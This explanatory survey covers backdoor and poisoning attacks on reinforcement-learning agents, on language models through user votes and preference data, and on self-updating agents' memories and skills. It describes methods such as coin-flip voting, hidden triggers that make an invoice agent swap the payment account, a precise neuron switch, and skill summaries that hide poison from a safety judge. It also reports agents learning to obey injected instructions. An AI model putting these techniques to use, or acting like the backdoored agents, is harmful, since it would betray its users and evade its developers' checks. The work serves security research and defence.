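Rathbun and colleagues compared the four attacks on agents trained with PPO, adding the trigger to 0.3% of steps in Atari games and 1% in MuJoCo. The table gives the success rate and then the benign return, averaged over five training runs.

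| Attack | Q\*bert | Breakout | Half Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 17,322 | – / 477 | – / 1,736 | – / 2,085 |
| TrojDRL | 88.2% / 17,113 | 98.5% / 495 | 20.3% / 604 | 25.6% / 985 |
| SleeperNets | 100% / 17,194 | 100% / 490 | 3.3% / 1,511 | 7.5% / 1,932 |
| Q-Incept | 100% / 17,749 | 100% / 456 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Daze | 99.3% / 18,052 | 97.6% / 466 | 92.4% / 1,628 | 94.1% / 2,322 |

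On Atari, Daze did nearly as well as the strongest attacks, even though it didn't use rewards. It had a large lead on the two simulated robots, but that result is less informative because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for agents with a fixed list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues adapted them to continuous actions, and better adaptations might perform much better. The trigger on these robots was also an extra number in the observation, which nobody could deliver through a real sensor.

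The trigger rate also understates how much of the training Daze disturbs, because it leaves out the steps the agent spends under random control. These made up another 2% of steps on Half Cheetah and at most 0.23% on Atari.

Success rates for the same attack vary a good deal between papers. TrojDRL reached 98.5% on Breakout in Rathbun and colleagues' tests, but only 27% in Vyas and colleagues' tests. Rathbun and colleagues used a version that overrides the agent's actions and gives larger rewards, so an attack's name alone is a poor guide to how well it will work.

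### Tests on physical robots

Rathbun and colleagues then moved two agents poisoned with Daze from simulation to real robots. One drove a small wheeled Turtlebot2 across an intersection after waiting for another robot to pass. The other controlled a Fetch robot that carried a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling in view of the robot's depth camera.

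In simulation, the agents took the target action 92% and 93% of the time. On hardware, the robot in the first task began to stop at the intersection, detected the foam and drove into the other robot. The robot in the second task turned sharply, hit a wall and dropped the ball. The hardware results are videos and speed measurements from two runs per task, with no success rate, so they show that a backdoor can survive the move to hardware but not how reliably.

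Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report success rates on a physical robot in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Their TurtleBot3 used a camera and a laser scanner to drive to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The researchers left its standard control software fully enabled, which limited its speed, smoothed its movements and was designed to prevent collisions. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle, meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop.

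| Attack | Reached the goal without the patch | Carried out the target behaviour with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| BadRL, which poisons selected important steps | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The attack uses an image generator to produce many versions of the patch during training and varies their size, angle and lighting. It adds them at the 5% of steps that most influence what the agent learns. Success fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch, and was 56.7% without the variations in size, angle and lighting.

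Huang and colleagues attribute the older attacks' poor results partly to the control software, which can suppress sudden movements. But when they replaced the varied patches with a fixed one and kept the same software, success still fell by about half. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be getting the robot to recognise the trigger.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials or the same agents' success rates in simulation, so we can't calculate how much the success rate drops from simulation to hardware. The headline figure also combines stopping, which collision avoidance would hardly prevent, with driving into an obstacle. The paper describes an attacker who can only alter some training data, but its algorithm also adds the attacker's objective to the training process. In practice, that attacker would have to run the training or supply the training code.

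### Who could plant one

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Who could plausibly do it |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Observations and rewards during training | A company hired to train the agent, or the supplier of an environment that also sets rewards |
| SleeperNets, Q-Incept | The record of episodes on the training computer | An insider or intruder |
| Daze | The simulator | Its developer, or a cloud service that runs it |
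| BAFFLE | Part of a fixed dataset | Whoever supplies the recorded data |
| TrojanentRL | The software component that stores the agent's experience | The publisher of that component |
| InfrectroRL | The finished weights | Someone who gets the developer to download an altered copy |

Li and colleagues describe BAFFLE as an attack on agents that learn from recorded data without further interaction. The last two attacks come from Vyas and colleagues. InfrectroRL doesn't involve training.

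In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues argued that an attacker who edits finished episodes needs no more access than one who changes each step, since both have broken into the training computer. The 2026 paper, which has three of the same authors, calls such access unrealistic because it often requires malware that can reach the victim's memory. An attacker who supplies a poisoned simulator doesn't need to break in, but must persuade developers to use it.

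An ordinary user of a finished robot cannot plant a backdoor, but a user who knew the trigger could set off an existing backdoor, for example by holding up a foam cross. Users have more influence over agents that keep learning from them, including language agents that store new skills.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Testing an agent on its normal task is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, since the attacker has tried to leave that performance unchanged. Kiourti and colleagues found that defences designed for backdoored image classifiers didn't work on their agents.

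BIRD and SHINE are two newer defences built for reinforcement learning. Vyas and colleagues tested them on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. With the trigger present, an agent poisoned by TrojDRL scored 20.0 after treatment with BIRD and 20.9 after SHINE. Both defences removed almost all the damage, and they also worked on Breakout and Space Invaders.

Neither BIRD nor SHINE worked against InfrectroRL, an attack that turns one neuron in each layer of the network into part of a switch. An agent with this backdoor still scored −19.9 after BIRD and −20.4 after SHINE. The first neuron takes input only from the pixels where the trigger appears, and the attacker sets its weights so that it stays off unless those pixels match the trigger almost exactly. Suppose the trigger is nine white pixels, each with value 1. With a weight of 10 on each and a constant of −89.9, the neuron's output is 90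 − 89.9 = 0.1. If one pixel is darker by just 0.01, the output falls to zero. Later neurons amplify the signal until it determines the action. A switch this precise would probably be hard to activate through a real camera, but on the digital frames of six Atari games, it produced the target action at least 99% of the time.

Retraining may not remove a backdoor if the developer reuses the compromised software. TrojanentRL is hidden in the component that stores experience for training, so every new agent trained with that component could acquire the same backdoor. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack would survive any defence based on retraining with the same code, but they infer this from how the attack works rather than from a test.

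Similarly, a developer whose only simulator is poisoned has no clean training data, which BIRD and some other defences need for comparison. The random actions and odd images might not attract attention, because developers often add both on purpose to prepare robots for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, but acknowledge that an inspection could miss the attack. They did not test whether reviewers would find Daze in a simulator's code.

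## Can a few users' ratings change a language model for everyone?

People who use a chat assistant can influence its training through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The model's weights usually don't change while people talk to it, so a vote has no immediate effect. But if the company later trains the model on the collected votes, they can affect the answers everyone gets.

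In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a malicious user could change a language model for everyone by rating its responses. With 200 poisoned ratings among 2,000, they got an open model to choose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions. At that volume, though, the attack didn't make the model repeat the falsehood when it answered in its own words.

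### How preference tuning works

A language model is a policy whose observation is the conversation so far, x, and whose action is a response, y, chosen with probability π(y|x). Companies first train the model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on people's judgements of which responses are better (preference tuning).

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher score r to the one they chose. If they chose y⁺ over y⁻, the reward model's loss is

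$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the loss shrinks as the gap between the scores grows. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, then trains the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measures how much more likely a response has become since then:

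$$h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The DPO loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y^+) - h(x,y^-)]\big)$$

where β is a constant that sets how strongly changes relative to the reference model count. Only the difference between the two responses matters. Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen response from 0.0010 to 0.0008 and that of the rejected one from 0.5 to 0.1. The loss falls, even though the model is now less likely to write the response that people preferred.

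A thumbs-up button rates one response at a time, so it doesn't produce pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is designed for this kind of data. With f = 1 for an upvote and f = −1 for a downvote, its loss is

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[h(x,y) - z(x)]\big)$$

Here z(x) is the average of h over the model's own responses to the prompt, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference overall. An upvote raises the response's probability relative to that average, and a downvote lowers it.

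### Annotators and ordinary users

Attackers differ in how much of a training example they can write. According to Hillel and colleagues, earlier attacks on preference data, including *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024), typically assume an attacker who controls both the prompt and the response. Such an attacker can put any falsehood into the data word for word.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker with less control. The attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and picks the better of two responses, but the model writes the responses. The annotator asks for something harmful, adds a secret word to the prompt, and marks the more harmful response as the better one. The aim is a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the word.

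The researchers simulated this by adding the secret word to some prompts in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and swapping the labels. Poisoning 212 conversations, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the word was present, a 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe response only 42.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% without poisoning.

Getting the backdoor into the language model itself required poisoning about 5% of the data, or more than 2,100 conversations. The attacker no longer rates anything during the PPO stage. The language model has to write a harmful response to a triggered prompt before the corrupted reward model can reward it. The attack also assumes that the company reuses the annotator's prompts during PPO and doesn't check the labels. Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5% of the data may be impractical.

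An ordinary user can write much the same things as this annotator. The main difference is that the annotator's ratings are certain to be collected for training, while a user's votes count only if the company trains on public feedback and doesn't filter them out. Hillel and colleagues note that providers periodically train on such feedback, citing OpenAI's 2025 account of how its model GPT-4o became too flattering.

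### A coin flip and a vote

A user who wants to upvote a falsehood must first get the model to write it. Hillel and colleagues do this by telling the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, depending on the result. For example, one sentence says that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, and the other says that no such species exists. The attacker upvotes the first and downvotes the second. In a stronger version, the prompt ends with the plain question "What is a wag?", so that the model learns to connect the false sentence with that question.

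Models follow such instructions fairly well. GPT-5 gave the attacker's sentence in 43% of 150 attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, did so in about 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, included it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text.

An even split is useful because the attacker needs the false answer to appear often but still have room to become more likely. To see this, suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p = σ(u), and training adjusts the number u. A simple policy-gradient learner changes u in proportion to the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the answer it gave. If an upvote is worth 1, each false answer moves u by an amount proportional to

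$$\frac{d \log p}{du} = 1-p$$

The model gives that answer with probability p, so the expected push per conversation is proportional to p(1 − p).

| Probability of the false answer | Push from each upvote | Expected push per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The coin flip is therefore about 25 times as effective per conversation as a prompt that produces the false answer 1% of the time. A rare false answer gives a bigger push when it appears, but the attacker would have to wait about 100 conversations for each one. Downvoting the true answer with a reward of −1 doubles the expected push at every value of p, so the coin flip remains the best choice.

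Hillel and colleagues' informal explanation, that the false answer should be likely enough to appear but not certain, agrees with the calculation above. They also explain the attack more formally, saying it works by choosing prompts for which the log-ratio h is close to zero. This can't be what makes the coin flip special, because when training starts from the reference model, the two models are initially identical. That makes h equal to log 1 = 0 for every response to every prompt, including responses the model would almost never write.

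The calculation covers only the model's answer to the coin-flip prompt. Only an experiment can show whether the change also affects the model's answers when someone simply asks about wags.

### What 200 poisoned examples changed

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 rated responses. Of these, 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback, and 200 were poisoned. They then tested the model without the coin-flip instruction. In one test, the model chose between a true and a false statement, or between secure and insecure code. In the other, it answered freely and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the poisoned content.

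| Poisoned content | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, coin flip only | 51% | No clear effect |
| Invented animal, coin flip and question | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| False statements placed directly in the training data | 97% | 93% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time. For the financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500, the rate was already 34%, because a small model often guesses wrong about such things. The attack barely changed scores on a short test of general knowledge, so a company that ran only that test would probably miss it.

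The coding result is the most worrying because it appeared in answers like those a real user would get. The poisoned examples rewarded code that connects to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the site's security certificate, which would let someone intercept the traffic. Hillel and colleagues don't report a comparable rate for open answers before the attack, so it's unclear how much of the 60% is due to the poisoning. Their example training and test prompts also ask for a connection to the same exchange, so we can't tell how far the flaw would spread to other code.

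### Where the attack was weak

The false facts hardly affected open answers. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples, the most in any of these combinations, the model still answered from what it had learned before. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of open answers.

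When the researchers instead wrote the falsehood directly into the training data as the response to an ordinary question, 200 examples were enough to make the model repeat it in 93% of open answers. So preference tuning can teach a model a false fact, but most of what the model learns from the coin-flip prompt seems to stay tied to similar prompts.

The multiple-choice test may make the attack look stronger than it is. Like the coin-flip prompt, it shows the model a true sentence and a false one and asks it to pick one. A model could learn to pick the false sentence from the pair without becoming more likely to produce it on its own. Different training settings could also explain some of the gap between the two tests. For open answers, the researchers lowered the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from breaking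 down.

Hillel and colleagues suggest that the code attack did better because it strengthened something the model could already do, while the other attacks had to override existing knowledge. That is plausible, though the experiments compare only a few examples of each kind.

The attack was also much weaker with DPO. With the same data, the researchers report 11% for the false multiple-choice answer and 5% for open answers. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but KTO's multiple-choice figures were 51% and 65%. The result shows that the attack isn't limited to KTO, but not that it works equally well with other methods.

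*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar weakness in a different DPO attack, meant to make models express negative views of AI when the topic came up. With 10% of the training pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The models had learned to rank poisoned responses above the alternatives, but this only partly changed what they wrote. One possible reason is that DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two responses, as in the example where both became less likely.

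DPO doesn't always offer this protection. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), attackers poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small model that answers questions about images. On two of the three tasks, the attack was strong by the second pass through the data and stayed strong through the fifth. These attackers could alter the dataset directly, so they had far more control than a user who can only vote on responses.

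### Could one user do it?

The abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* says that "a single unprivileged user" can cause persistent, system-wide changes to a model's behaviour. One person could cast enough votes. An attacker who votes on both outcomes of the coin flip gets a usable example from every conversation, so 200 examples take 200 conversations, or about 400 if the attacker only upvotes the false answer. The change would also be system-wide, since a company that trains one model on everyone's feedback gives the same weights to all its users.

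But a script cast these votes, not users. It assembled the training examples from sentences the researchers had generated in advance and assigned the ratings automatically. The separate coin-flip tests show that models would write such sentences often enough to make the simulation reasonable. The tests leave open whether a company would keep the conversations, accept 200 nearly identical votes from one account, and train on them without further checks. Hillel and colleagues tested only open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

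In the main experiments, the attacker also supplied a tenth of all the feedback. If a company trained on a million ratings, 200 ratings would be 0.02% of the total. The danger from one user therefore depends on whether more honest feedback dilutes the attack.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Hillel and colleagues tested whether adding clean examples would dilute the effect of the false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poisoned data. Across their tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ones concern other subjects and do little to push it back.

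The best evidence for this pattern comes from attacks on other kinds of training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents were designed to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked in models of every size with 250, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

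The researchers found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and fitted a formula to the results. With k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the attack success rate is approximately

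$$0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so the small difference between the two numbers matters more than their exact values.

These attackers wrote the poisoned answers themselves, which users who only vote cannot do. The results therefore support Hillel and colleagues' finding about dilution, but they do not show that 250 votes would plant a backdoor in a commercial model.

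Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the share of poisoned data may matter more in RLHF. When they poisoned 3% of the data and ran PPO through it twice, the backdoor worked, but less well than with 5% and a single pass. This was despite the model training on more poisoned prompts, about 2,550 counting repeats, compared with 2,130. This is only one comparison, and a model may learn less from a repeated prompt than from two different ones. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr also didn't vary the amount of clean data separately.

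### When honest ratings push back

The mathematics of DPO shows how dilution can protect a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses an attacker who can change stored labels but can't add new comparisons. It studies a simple kind of model that describes each response by a list of features and multiplies them by weights θ. For one comparison, let d be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other one, and let m = β(θ − θ_ref)·d. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

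$$\text{original label: } -\beta\,(1-\sigma(m))\,d \qquad\qquad \text{flipped label: } \beta\,\sigma(m)\,d$$

The gradients for the two labels differ by βd. The term σ(m) cancels, so flipping a label shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the model's current weights are.

This turns the attack into a problem of choosing which shifts to add together. Training settles where the total gradient is zero. If the clean data gives a gradient g at the weights the attacker wants, the attacker must find labels whose shifts add up to −g. No feature list is longer than 1, so d is no longer than 2 and each flip contributes at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

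$$\frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. If β is 0.1 and g has length 10, that is 50 flips. The gradient g is mostly a sum over all the comparisons in the dataset, so doubling the data with more comparisons of the same kind would roughly double g, and with it the minimum number of flips. The same work cites a related result by Nika and colleagues for attackers who add false comparisons instead of changing existing ones, where the number they need grows in proportion to the dataset.

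In one test on real data, the researchers took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, flipped seven labels, and made the resulting policy the attacker's target. Both of their methods recovered the seven flips. However, the setup guaranteed that the target was reachable, and the attacker knew the features and could edit the dataset, so the test gives little evidence of what users could do.

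Some labels are more useful to an attacker than others. *SAFER* (2025) found that flipping between 0.5% and 5% of a reward model's training labels at random made little difference. Flipping labels chosen for their relevance to safety made the model worse at judging safety, but left its ability to judge ordinary chat mostly intact. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, however, choosing the most harmful conversations to poison was hardly better than choosing at random, perhaps because the secret word in the poisoned examples already distinguished them from the rest.

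These findings about number and share are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much honest data bears on the same behaviour. Honest users never rate answers about wags or prompts containing a secret trigger, so their votes do little to counter attacks on those answers. If the attacker wants to change how a model answers common questions, many honest ratings will push the other way. Similarly, attackers needed about 29% of visits to make the two-article recommender promote the worse article, because everyone else kept clicking on the better one. A single user is therefore a greater threat to a model's answers on obscure subjects than to its general behaviour.

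Souly and colleagues' tests of later training fit this explanation. After planting the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, they trained the model further on German questions with English answers, which directly opposed the backdoored behaviour. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In a separate test on Llama, where all the poisoned data came early in training, it took about 100,000 ordinary clean examples to bring the success rate close to zero.

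Ordinary training can also weaken the effect of data poisoned at earlier stages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that learned from planted public discussions to favour particular names. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

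Hillel and colleagues showed experimentally that false votes can change a model's weights. They didn't put the poisoned models through a later round of honest feedback, so their results don't show how long the change would last in a product whose developer keeps training it.

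## What goes wrong when an agent updates itself from its own conversations?

The votes in Hillel and colleagues' experiments could change a model only after its developer ran another round of training. Some assistants now learn without their developer retraining them. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that reads its user's files, sends messages and carries out tasks. Add-on software can update it automatically from its own conversations.

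An agent that updates itself from its own conversations can change its memory, its written skills or its weights. The memory holds records of past interactions, which the software later looks up and adds to the model's input. The owner can read and delete a memory or a skill, but can only find out what a change in the weights has done by testing how the agent behaves.

### How a conversation becomes a lasting change

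In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two add-ons for OpenClaw. MetaClaw writes skills, and OpenClaw-RL changes weights. (This is not the Wang group that attacked KataGo.)

Suppose a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete the task described in it, then thanks the agent for doing so. With MetaClaw, a second language model reads excerpts from the conversation when the session ends and writes at most three skills. Each has a name, a category, a description of when to use it, and a procedure. MetaClaw saves them in a library without changing the agent's weights. When the user next asks for something, it adds at most 21 saved skills to the agent's instructions: six general ones, ten from one category of task, and five about common mistakes.

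This selection is crude. MetaClaw picks the category by matching keywords in the request, and uses the first category in the library if nothing matches. Within each group, it takes skills in the order it stored them. The agent can therefore receive skills that have little to do with its task.

OpenClaw-RL records the same conversation and uses the original model to score each of the agent's turns by what happened next, which is the tool's result after a tool call and the user's next message after a reply. The model scores each turn three times as 1, 0 or −1, and the majority score becomes the reward, or 0 if all three differ. A policy-gradient update then makes turns with a reward of 1 more likely and turns with a reward of −1 less likely. The update changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

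The user never has to press a rating button, because a thank-you or a complaint in the next message serves as the rating.

### Memories that one user writes and another uses

If several users share an agent's memory store, a memory poisoned by one user can harm another. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called MINJA. The attacker has no direct access to the store and only sends queries, which lead the agent to save harmful records. The agent can later retrieve one of those records while working for somebody else. Its behaviour then changes without any change to its weights, as happened with the bandit agent that consulted a record of false rewards.

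A filter can look for records that contain harmful instructions, but *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which every record is correct. The attack, "obsessive experience poisoning" (OEP), targets agents that periodically review their past tasks and write general rules into a shared memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits unusual problems with solutions that work only under unusual conditions. Each solution comes with a warning that something terrible would happen if the agent didn't use it.

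For example, averaging two speeds gives a car's overall average speed if the car spends equal time at each, but not if it covers equal distances at each. An agent that has solved several equal-time problems might write down the rule "always average the speeds" and then get the ordinary problems wrong. The warnings are meant to make the agent treat the rule as important.

The table shows each agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks after normal learning and after the attack. LangChain is a common framework for building agents.

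| Agent | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 91.4% → 40.3% | 87.1% → 42.9% | 98.3% → 86.8% |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | 92.9% → 38.6% | 85.7% → 44.9% | 99.1% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 98.9% → 28.6% | 93.1% → 69.4% | 100% → 96.5% |

Accuracy in tool use fell much less, but the agents needed more than twice as many steps per task, so the attack would still raise the operator's costs.

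The paper suggests that more capable agents may be more vulnerable, but its results are mixed. GPT-5.4 lost more than GPT-4o in maths (70 percentage points against just over 50) but less in medicine (24 against more than 40). The two models also ran in different software, so the comparison is weak evidence of how capability affects vulnerability.

OEP did much worse when another group tested it on different systems. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, two systems that write skills, and found attack success rates from 0% to 20.5% across three kinds of task. The storage and tasks were different, and the paper was comparing OEP with an attack of its own, so this isn't a straight replication. Still, it suggests that the large losses in the table depend on how an agent turns its experience into rules.

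### A backdoor planted with ordinary requests

Skills can also let one user influence others. A system called SkillClaw collects sessions from many users, has a language model turn them into skills, and distributes these to everyone. No user can edit a skill directly, which rules out the simplest attacks.

In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) asked whether a user could plant a backdoor anyway. Their attacker can submit tasks and read the replies, but can't see the skill, choose which records the system learns from, or interfere with the model that writes the skill. In their example, an agent manages a company's invoices. Whenever a task contains a certain phrase, the poisoned agent makes the requested edit and also replaces the payment account with the attacker's. The requested edit looks right, so nobody notices the changed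 account until the attacker has been paid.

The attacker has to overcome three obstacles. The agent has no reason to perform an action unrelated to its task. Even if it does, the skill-writing model may not identify what triggered the action, and if it does, it may discard the rule as a one-off. The attacker's requests therefore include examples of when the extra action is and isn't wanted, and ask the agent to state the rule before applying it. The attacker repeats this across different tasks, and mixes in normal requests so that the skill still works when the trigger is absent.

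Luo and colleagues tested the attack on question answering, document analysis and spreadsheet editing. Each system learned from 40 records, 20 of which contained the trigger. The agent then received 40 new tasks, half of them with the trigger. The extra action was harmless, such as adding a particular code to the answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed this action exactly and completed the original task correctly. The table shows average attack success for Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, with two systems that write skills.

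| What the attacker's requests contained | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| The trigger and the extra action | 6.1% | 18.3% |
| The rule, stated outright | 20.6% | 46.7% |
| The full attack | 45.6% | 51.1% |

The agent learned the rule more firmly than these success rates show. An attack counted as a success only if the agent also completed the task correctly, which it did on only 50.0% of triggered tasks with SkillOpt and 52.2% with Trace2Skill. On those tasks, it performed the extra action about 91% and 98% of the time, respectively. Writing the rule directly into the skill file produced a success rate of 51.7%, hardly better than the full attack on Trace2Skill.

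Attacks succeeded more often with more capable models, mostly because those models completed more of the tasks. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on SkillOpt and 70.6% on Trace2Skill.

The attack also worked with fewer poisoned records, reaching a 39.4% success rate on SkillOpt with five triggered records among 40. The rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7% when the poisoned skill was updated up to five more times using only clean records. Clean records never contain the trigger, so nothing in them would lead the skill-writing model to remove the rule.

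Small differences between these figures mean little, because the same attack, with 20 triggered records among 40, scored 45.6% in the main SkillOpt test and 51.7% in the test that varied the number of records. A larger limitation is that the attacker's share of the records was high even in the smallest test, at one in eight. The trigger was also an artificial label that the researchers added to the test tasks. A real attacker would need a phrase that already appears in other people's work, or a way to insert one.

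### What survives when an agent summarises its experience

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller share. Its attacker adds whole records to a shared pool, each with an unsafe step written to look like the reason the task succeeded. In *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker also adds records to the pool, but describes the harmful action as something routine, such as a backup. In SkillPoison, the attacker uses only genuine, successful runs, choosing which ones the system learns from and attaching notes that explain why they succeeded.

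| Attack | What the attacker controls | What has to survive the summary | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEP | Their own queries to an agent with shared memory | A correct method, without the conditions that made it correct | Maths accuracy fell from 91.4% to 40.3% with GPT-4o |
| Luo and colleagues | Their own queries | A trigger and the action that goes with it | 45.6% and 51.1% of triggered tasks |
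| Chen and colleagues | 3 of 30 records | An unsafe step that seems useful | Present in 91.0% and 61.5% of the skills written |
| SkillJack | Records placed in the pool | A harmful action with a harmless description | 56.2% of target tasks on one system, 89.2% on another |
| SkillPoison | The choice of successful runs, and notes on them | A habit, without its limits | 17.9% to 95.7%, depending on the system and task |

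The percentages measure different things. Luo and colleagues checked what the agent did, while Chen and colleagues checked only whether the unsafe step appeared in the skill's text. Chen and colleagues never had an agent use the skill, and they switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. The SkillJack figures count tasks for which the system selected a skill that a pattern check or a language model judged harmful, so they don't show that an agent would have carried out the action.

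Subject to those limits, Chen and colleagues' results again suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Three poisoned records among 100 still put the unsafe step into the skill in 22 of 25 trials. A single poisoned record was much less effective, probably because the skill-writing model looks for repeated patterns.

The SkillJack study found that **summarising can hide an attack from a safety check**. A language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX wrote from them. Part of that drop may be because SkillX split 65 records into 264 skills, about four each. If the harmful step from each record ended up in just one skill, even a perfect judge would flag only about a quarter of the skills. A second system, Anything2Skill, gives a cleaner comparison because it produced roughly one skill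 per record, and detection still fell from 100% to 44.4%.

The judge seems to have relied heavily on the skills' labels. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% when it was given only their content and 10.0% when it was also given their names and descriptions.

Deleting the poisoned records afterwards didn't remove the skills. SkillX selected a harmful skill on 10 of 25 target tasks before the deletion and on 8 after it. Ying and colleagues report this as 80% persistence, but that figure rests on 10 cases. If a system keeps skills separately from the records they came from, someone has to delete both.

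SkillPoison raises a harder problem because each run it uses is genuine and each answer is correct. On a logical inference test, the attack cut AutoSkill's accuracy from 94% to 24%. The attack also needed the attacker's notes, which explained the success in a way that encouraged the system to apply the habit too widely. When Zhang and colleagues removed the notes but kept the same runs, accuracy was 96%. An attacker who can add such notes has much more access than an ordinary user.

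Zhang and colleagues also retested two of the other attacks. SkillJack put its complete target behaviour into a skill in 3 of 9 attempts on Trace2Skill and none of 9 on AutoSkill. Chen and colleagues' attack failed in all 18 attempts, although Chen and colleagues had reported a 61.5% success rate on Trace2Skill. Yet in the main experiments of the same SkillPoison paper, both attacks' success rates sometimes exceeded 80%. Results that vary this much between tests don't reliably show how often any of these attacks would work on a new system.

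### Praise that teaches an agent to obey strangers

An agent can learn something dangerous even when nobody poisons what it learns from. Wang, Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a user often asks an agent to read a file and complete the task it describes. The request is reasonable, and the user is pleased when the agent does it. But a stranger can also put instructions in a file, email or chat post that the agent reads, an attack called **indirect prompt injection**. The agent should follow instructions in a file only when the user has asked it to.

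Wang and colleagues first let OpenClaw learn from conversations in which the user did ask. One file, for example, contained a short memo and a line requesting a new file with a given name. A script playing the user checked whether the agent had actually created the file, then either sent a fixed message of praise or pointed out what was missing. The agent either learned from 12 such conversations using MetaClaw or went through 64 rounds of weight updates using OpenClaw-RL.

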